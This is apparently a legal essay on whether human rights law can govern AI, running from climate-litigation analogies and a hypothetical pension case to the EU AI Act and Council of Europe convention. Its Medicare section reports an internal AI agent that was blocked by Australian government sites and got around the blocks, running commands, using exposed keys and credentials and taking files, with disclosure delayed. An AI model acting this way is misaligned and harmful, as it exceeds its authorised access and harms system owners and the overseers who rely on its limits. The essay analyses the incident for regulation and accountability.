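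Vanuatu led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change. In 1991, when the science was less settled, its ambassador had told climate negotiators that "the proof, we fear, will kill us", which Druzin and colleagues quote in support of early action on AI. In July 2025 the court held unanimously that states must use due diligence, including regulating companies, to prevent significant harm to the climate. It judged the seriousness of a risk by both its probability and its severity, so an unlikely disaster can matter if it would be bad enough. Druzin and colleagues need this reasoning for their argument about AI. The opinion does not bind states, and the duty it explains concerns the environment. A lawyer could try to connect it with AI through *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines in Albanian waters, in which the same court held that a state must not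 knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

The comparison fails mainly because governments have not agreed on a tolerable level of extinction risk from AI, and there is no unit for measuring one country's contribution to it. The Dutch judges, by contrast, took the 25 per cent from the bottom of a range that the UN's climate science panel had set out for developed countries, and that states had repeatedly referred to in their negotiations. The Swiss case similarly depended on a global temperature goal that states had agreed in Paris, and on a quantity of carbon that scientists can calculate from it. Heat was also already killing older women in Switzerland, so the judges didn't have to rely on forecasts alone.

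An AI claimant would have one advantage over a climate claimant. Greenhouse gases come from billions of sources, and governments often argue that their share is too small to matter. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a government with one of them in its territory can hardly argue that its choices make no difference.

### Could regulation cost lives?

Critics argue that advocates of precaution overlook the harms of delay. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the extinction risk. Castro and McLaughlin, of a Washington technology think tank, warn that precaution would slow innovation and economic growth.

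Druzin and colleagues respond that Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar whom McGinnis cites against the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower version of it. Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle applies to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Under it, regulators should allow a large margin of safety but choose the cheapest effective measures.

This is a better answer to the argument about economic growth than to one about patients. People whom AI could cure have a right to life too, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use AI to protect it. To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year in hospitals, and a safety review would delay it by three months, during which 2,500 people would die whom it could have saved. The review would also halve the chance, whatever it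 is, that the model helps somebody kill ten million people.

If the chance is one in 1,000, the review saves 5,000 lives on average, twice as many as are lost because of it. If the chance is one in 10,000, it saves 500 and does more harm than good. Lives saved equal lives lost at one in 2,000, and nobody can tell a judge whether the chance for a real model is above or below that.

A judge who can't tell whether restricting AI would save more lives than it would lose by delaying treatments should leave burdensome measures, such as a long moratorium, to parliament. The objection has much less force against lighter measures. Neither a review during the model's training nor a duty to report dangerous test results need delay anybody's treatment. Finding out how large the risk is would also help parliament decide whether anything more is justified.

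### If everyone is in danger, who can sue?

The Human Rights Committee hears complaints only from victims. The Torres Strait islanders qualified because their islands were unusually exposed to the sea. A person who fears that AI will cause human extinction is no more exposed than anyone else, and so may not qualify.

European case law is no easier for claimants. The four women who sued Switzerland as individuals failed because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough to need individual protection. Their association succeeded, but the court justified this by the special features of climate change, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it refused to let associations sue over toxic waste on the same basis. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge an older precedent that is closer to AI, *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station objected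 to the renewal of its licence. They lost because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a specific, grave and imminent danger. The case concerned access to a court rather than the right to life, but it suggests how judges might treat a small chance of a technological catastrophe.

A narrower complaint would have a better chance. Patients whose hospital lets software set their drug doses are a distinct group, as are people who live beside a chemical plant that software controls.

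The broader claim depends more on the choice of forum than on the wording of the right. The African Commission does not require complainants to be victims, and Kenya's constitution lets people sue in the public interest. Dutch law lets foundations do so, which is how Urgenda and the opponents of SyRI reached court. These forums could hear the argument, but few of the leading developers are within their jurisdiction.

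The argument is weakest in the United States and China, the main homes of AI developers. Nobody can enforce the ICCPR in American courts, and in *DeShaney* (1989) the US Supreme Court held that the constitution generally does not oblige the state to protect people from private violence. China has signed the ICCPR but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life binds even states that have not ratified the treaty, as customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Even if it does, a person in either country would have no court in which to make that argument.

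No court or treaty body is known to have decided whether a state violated the right to life by failing to regulate dangerous AI. The argument that such a failure violates the right has so far appeared in academic articles and online essays.

### What a judge could order

An order to assess the danger is the most realistic. A judge could require a government to identify which AI systems in its hospitals, power grid and water supply could kill people if they failed, name an authority to supervise them, publish its findings and report back to the court within a year. A similar order in *Cannavacciuolo* gave Italy two years to draw up a strategy for the polluted area, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform.

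If a government already has an AI strategy, a judge could order the government to carry it out. In *Leghari* (2015), a Pakistani farmer complained that the government was neglecting its climate policy. The Lahore High Court relied on the right to life, among other rights, and set up a commission of officials and experts to supervise the policy's implementation. By 2018 the commission reported that the authorities had completed about two-thirds of the priority actions. This model suits the many countries that have published an AI strategy and done little with it, and it doesn't require the judge to settle any scientific dispute.

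Some courts could also set a deadline for legislation. In *Neubauer* the German judges found no breach of the duty to protect life, but they held that the climate act unfairly shifted the burden of cutting emissions onto later generations. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set targets for the years after 2030. Dutch judges have less power over parliament. In *Urgenda* they ordered a result and let the government choose the means. That worked because emissions can be measured, but a similar order to make AI "safe" would be too vague to enforce.

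Judges are very unlikely to ban a particular general-purpose model, decide how capable a model may become, or halt development across an industry, because they lack the necessary expertise and human rights law leaves states discretion. They also can't make other governments sign a treaty, although Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution obliges states to cooperate.

Courts can do more once people have died, because the right to life then also requires an investigation and a proper response from the justice system. After the explosion in Istanbul, a Turkish court convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties and gave them suspended fines worth about €9.70. The European Court of Human Rights found that this inadequate response was a separate violation of the right to life.

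## Where do human rights duties fall short for general-purpose and frontier models?

Most of the systems that courts have stopped did one job for one public body. SyRI looked for benefit fraud, and Idaho's formula set care budgets. A general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs for millions of customers, and its developer may not know what most of them use it for. A frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, can also cause harm during training, before it has any customers.

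### A benefits claim and a model built abroad

A hypothetical country has a bill of rights and a data protection act but no AI law. Its social affairs ministry receives 200,000 applications a year for a survivor's pension. A local contractor has built a screening tool that sends each application to a general-purpose model on an American developer's servers. The model labels each one "pay" or "refer", and clerks refuse nearly every application marked "refer". A widow is refused a pension because the model misread a handwritten letter confirming her marriage.

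She could sue the ministry, the developer or both.

| Stage | Claim against the ministry | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | The constitution and treaties bind it directly | The constitution binds it only if rights apply between private parties |
| Forum | Any national court that reviews officials | A national court, if it has power over a company with no presence there |
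| Proof | The ministry must justify its own system | She must show what went wrong inside a model held abroad |
| Remedy | Cancel the refusal, pay arrears, suspend the tool | Change a model that many others use |

Her claim against the ministry is strong. The ministry chose the tool and told its clerks how to treat the answers, and those are acts of the state even though a contractor wrote the software. She is entitled to reasons, and the ministry doesn't give her any by citing the model's output. It also can't withhold them on the ground that the developer keeps the model's workings secret. Under the Houston judge's approach, a public body that can't explain its method has to use a different one.

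She may find discrimination easier to prove than people scored by purpose-built software, because anyone can buy access to a general-purpose model. Her lawyers could write 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the surname. Suppose the model refers 60 of those with majority surnames and 110 of those with minority surnames. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and the lawyers would have found it without seeing the source code. They would need the contractor's exact instructions to the model, which a judge can order the ministry to hand over. They would also need the same version of the model, and developers regularly retire old versions, so they should run the test well before the trial.

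If the claimant wins, the judge can cancel the refusal, award arrears and suspend the tool until the ministry has tested it, but the developer does not have to cooperate with any of this.

### Why the developer is out of reach

The developer sells access over the internet and has no office, staff or property in the widow's country. In *Meareg* the judge let the case against Meta continue partly because moderators had worked in Nairobi, but the widow has no such link. She has one advantage over a Facebook user, because she never accepted the developer's terms and so never agreed to sue in California. But even if she won at home, she would need an American court to enforce the ruling. American courts are much more willing to enforce a foreign award of money than a foreign order to change a product.

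She can't hold the United States responsible for failing to control the company either. The American government denies that the ICCPR applies outside its territory, and American courts can't enforce the treaty anyway.

The developer would also deny causing the refusal. The contractor wrote the instructions, the ministry decided what "refer" would mean, and a clerk signed the letter. The developer's terms may even forbid customers to automate welfare decisions. The *SCHUFA* ruling would not help her much, because SCHUFA sold its scores for lending decisions, whereas the ministry is one of millions of customers for a model that also writes letters and fixes software. Shany (2025) warns in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that the right to an effective remedy could erode when it is hard to find someone responsible along a long chain of suppliers.

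Data protection law only partly helps. Many data protection acts put the main duties on the body that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the ministry, and lighter ones on a company that only processes the data for it. If the developer kept the applications and trained its next model on them, it would take on the main duties for that use under these acts, because it would be using the widow's data for its own purposes.

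Lack of access to the model is another obstacle. The ministry has a contract and some logs, but not the model or its training data. The most useful evidence would probably be the developer's tests of how well the model reads handwriting in the widow's language. Section 1782 of the US federal judicial code lets a federal judge order a company to hand over documents for use in a foreign case, but the judge can refuse, and the widow would need an American lawyer to make the request.

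The hardest problem for a court is that many customers share one model. If a pension screening tool reads a claimant's language poorly, retraining the underlying model to read it better could make the model worse at something else, and a judge who has heard evidence about one pension scheme can't weigh the effects on everyone else. Dozens of ministries in other countries may be using the same model with the same fault. Claimants would have to win a separate case against each ministry, and each ruling would repair one screening tool but leave the fault in the model.

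Human rights duties could reach developers indirectly through procurement. A judge could find that a ministry acted unreasonably by buying an AI tool without test results in local languages, notice of new versions and a right to audit. The next contract would then have to include those terms, and the developer would have to accept them or lose the sale. A large government could probably insist on them, and several governments buying together might, but a small ministry that signs up online on standard terms could not.

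### The Medicare breach

In the pension example, a court can at least review the ministry's decision. But in June 2026 an AI agent, a model that acts on computers by itself, broke into an Australian government website, and no public body had decided to use the agent.

The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The model was trying to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the site repeatedly blocked it, the model got around the blocks, read non-public files and wrote its own files to the server. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model lacked the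 safety measures in OpenAI's public products.

OpenAI's models went into the websites of four agencies that month:

| Agency | What the models did | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare site | Ran commands on the server and took internal files | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used a key left in the open to download survey totals | 10 September |
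| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used login details embedded in a public crime map to fetch settings and logs | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to get round access controls, but apparently downloaded only public files | 24 September |

OpenAI found the breaches by reviewing old training runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but the company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

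OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the events occurred during "internal training and evaluation". On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted botching its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

### Which right did the agent violate?

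The right to privacy, though the obvious candidate, does not fit the known facts. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that the agent had reached aggregated medical statistics and no individual's medical data (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). Accounts differ on whether it also took login credentials, but a server password reveals nothing about a patient. OpenAI first said by email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, whereas Stanciuc, writing after the company's fuller statement, reports that it took some.

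No other right fits the case better. Nobody died or lost a benefit. Altering the published figures might have affected the public's access to information, but nobody has reported that the agent did this. On the evidence so far, the agent violated nobody's human rights.

Nobody could therefore have brought a human rights claim. The injured party was Services Australia, a government agency, and government agencies have no human rights. Australia has no national bill of rights, so a citizen could not have sued on human rights grounds in a national court. She could have complained to the Human Rights Committee, as the Torres Strait islanders did, but the Committee would have asked how the breach affected her personally.

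Suppose OpenAI's agent had copied 10,000 patients' records from the government site it broke into. Privacy would then clearly be at stake, yet the patients' best human rights claim would be against Australia, for failing to keep their data secure. A state that leaves keys and passwords on public web pages, as two of the four agencies did, would struggle to defend itself.

The patients could also sue OpenAI under an ordinary Australian statute, which since June 2025 has let people claim for serious invasions of privacy. They would have to prove that the invasion was intentional or reckless. OpenAI did not intend its model to enter a health database, so the case would depend on whether it was reckless to give a model without the usual safeguards access to the live internet. A court might well find that it was, especially for a second incident, because by then the company would know what its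 models could do.

Australian computer crime law raises the same difficulty. To commit the basic offence of accessing restricted data, a person must intend the access and know it is unauthorised, and no OpenAI employee seems to have known about the access at the time. The government asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government is considering making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed.

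### What control of a frontier model needs

The Medicare breach did little damage, but the same behaviour could do much more in a hospital's network or a power company's. Preventing that requires someone to check models and developers before anybody is hurt. Human rights duties can supply only part of this:

| What control needs | Can a human rights duty supply it? |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Partly: a state must test what it uses, and may have to make companies in its territory test |
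| Incident reporting | Partly: people in danger have a claim to be told, but near misses fall outside it |
| Outside evaluators | Barely: courts can appoint experts in a lawsuit, but not standing inspectors of a developer |
| Power to stop a release | Mostly no: a court can stop a public body from using a model |
| Safety rules for training and internal use | No, unless the state legislates |

The existing duties that come closest to covering these models concern testing. Judges faulted South Wales Police for not checking its software for bias, and *SERAC* requires impact studies before major industrial projects. These duties fall on the state that uses or licenses a system, so they help where a ministry buys a model but do little in a country where nobody develops one. Testing before release would not have prevented the Medicare breach, which happened during training and testing.

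A state's duty to inform the public about dangerous activities applies when a government knows of a danger and stays silent. In June the Australian government did not know of the danger, so a duty to report it would have had to fall on OpenAI. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, criticised the timing and method of the company's disclosure. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, including for models that misbehave without causing a cyber incident. A claimant could hardly derive such a rule from the right to privacy when nobody's privacy had been violated.

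Rights litigation is least able to stop a model's release. Where constitutional rights bind companies, as in Kenya, a judge could in principle prohibit a company from offering a dangerous model, as Justice Aburili prohibited iris scanning without a proper impact assessment. But in that case a statute specified the missing step, and the company had operators in the country. A judge asked to halt a frontier model before release would have neither advantage, and would have to rule on dangers that experts disagree about.

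The duty to protect might require a state to pass a law that fills these gaps, and one argument for this rests on the right to life, but that law would itself be AI-specific legislation. Australia is planning such legislation without a court order. Its government announced on 10 November that it would create an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The legislation is due in 2027.

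### The EU's powers and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act already covers most of the functions in the table. Since August 2025 developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

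The Commission does not need a victim or proof that anyone's rights suffered. It also deals with the model itself, so one decision can reach every product built on it, which forty separate pension cases could not do. The Commission can act against a model already on the market, but the Act does not require approval before release.

It is disputed whether these powers cover what happened in June. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the exemption covers such testing. They have a good argument from the wording, since OpenAI had not released the model that entered the Medicare site.

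The weaker of two replies is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a working government server is plainly operating in them. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, which is not what OpenAI was doing. The stronger reply relies on Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with major risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. This reply works better against a company that already sells powerful models in Europe, as OpenAI does, than against one that has released nothing.

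The Commission may soon test this point. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Even if the Commission wins, Article 55 covers risks to the EU, so an intrusion in Canberra would matter mainly as evidence of what the models might do in Europe.

Druzin and colleagues are right that the text of the AI Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. But the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, lists loss of control over a model among the risks they must assess. It also sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the type, whereas OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia.

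### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention that the Council of Europe drew up to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force once five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. It was not yet in force when Shany wrote in November 2025.

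The convention treats research more sensibly than the AI Act does. Both exclude systems that nobody can use yet, but Article 3 of the convention covers testing that has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Testing a model that can break into a health agency's server has that potential, even if the model found only statistics this time. A government bound by the convention would therefore struggle to argue that its laboratories' tests fall outside the treaty.

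The weakness of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is its vagueness. For example, Article 8 requires each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context, and Article 9 requires measures to ensure accountability for harm to human rights. Shany finds that such wording gives governments relatively little guidance. The drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights. They dropped the idea because they thought agreement was politically impossible, according to people who took part in both the negotiations and Shany's later consultations.

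The convention also lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, and a government need not apply the treaty's obligations to them. It has no court and no complaints procedure for individuals, and its parties supervise one another through reports and meetings. It would add little to the widow's existing constitutional and treaty protections. A party that hosts a frontier developer would be accountable for slightly more, since Article 16 calls on it to require testing before first use "where appropriate" and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

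### Do existing rights miss what is peculiar to AI?

Scholars disagree about whether these gaps are a fault in human rights law or just mark its limits. McGregor, Murray and Ng (2019) argue in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* that human rights law already provides what was missing from debates about algorithms. In their view, it provides a shared account of what counts as harm, can assign different responsibilities to the bodies involved, and applies from a system's conception through its use. Sometimes it leads to the conclusion that a public body should not use the system at all. The pension example supports their argument almost completely for the ministry but less for the developer, because human rights law can describe that company's responsibility, as the UN's Guiding Principles do, without giving the widow any way to enforce it. Their article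 is also about algorithms that make or inform decisions, and the Medicare agent was doing neither.

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes using negative rights to govern future autonomous systems. These are claims that others leave a person alone, such as the rights not to be killed or tortured. They would form a basis for international regulation and for constraints that engineers build into AI systems, so that a system in an unfamiliar situation would recognise what it must not do. Negative rights suit this purpose because most governments already accept them and lawyers have long experience of what they mean in practice. They would be a sound minimum, but an agent that respected all of them could still have entered the Medicare site, because doing so violated nobody's rights. It would also have needed a rule against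 unauthorised access, which is closer to computer crime law than to human rights.

Hin-Yan Liu (2021) argues in *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections* that bias and surveillance are the easy problems, because human rights law already recognises them as wrongs. He worries more about harms that nobody has yet named, arising from the new things AI makes possible. He wants researchers to search for these harms systematically, and he wants to end what he sees as human rights law's monopoly over how societies recognise and remedy suffering.

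The Medicare breach partly supports Liu's argument, since human rights law has no term for what went wrong. But Australian lawyers would recognise it as unauthorised access to a computer. The difficulty was that the law requires a person who intended the access. That is a reason to amend the criminal law, as Australia is considering, but it does not show that human rights law is the only law that can identify such harms.

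Shany's criticism is more specific. He accepts that privacy and equality law cover much of what AI does, and thinks the trouble is that they cover other matters only in part or without enough detail. He proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven headings:

| Proposed right | What existing human rights law already offers |
|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Rights to health, education and the benefits of science, which imply access in some cases |
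| Protection of privacy | A general right, with little detail on consent or on what systems may infer |
| Freedom from bias and unfairness | A ban on discrimination, mainly for recognised groups |
| Transparency | Duties in trials and some official decisions, but no general right |
| Protection from manipulation | Freedom of thought and opinion, with no definition of manipulation |
| A human decision and human contact | Fair trial guarantees and the ban on degrading treatment |
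| Accountability | The right to an effective remedy, without rules on which company must answer |

Judges could fill these gaps by interpreting existing rights more broadly, but Shany sees a danger in that. When judges and expert committees extend a right further than governments agreed to, they provoke a political backlash. They also create what he calls "mega-rights", such as privacy, which become so broad that their limits are unclear. He would rather have representative bodies write the new norms, so that governments and companies have less excuse to ignore them.

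Shany acknowledges that human rights lawyers have a reason to resist calls for a new right. If they say that existing law leaves a gap, a ministry can quote them in court against a claimant before any new right exists. The African Commission's draft study carries the same risk because it finds such a gap. Some of the experts Shany consulted at Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria preferred to keep developing existing law through judgments and case studies. For benefit decisions, the cases from The Hague, Idaho and Houston suggest that they are right, because claimants there won without a new right.

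Shany's argument is stronger on automated decisions by companies, where a customer often has no right to have a human look at her case. It does not help much with frontier models, because his seven rights belong to people whom a system affects, and in the Medicare breach there was no such person. For now, he also sets aside whether the new rights would legally bind companies.

The experts Shany consulted broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely and that governments would probably water down any they agreed to. He therefore recommends starting with a non-binding text that courts could use to interpret existing treaties and governments could later turn into law. His model is the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which became binding treaty law in two covenants that the UN adopted in 1966 but that did not enter into force until 1976.
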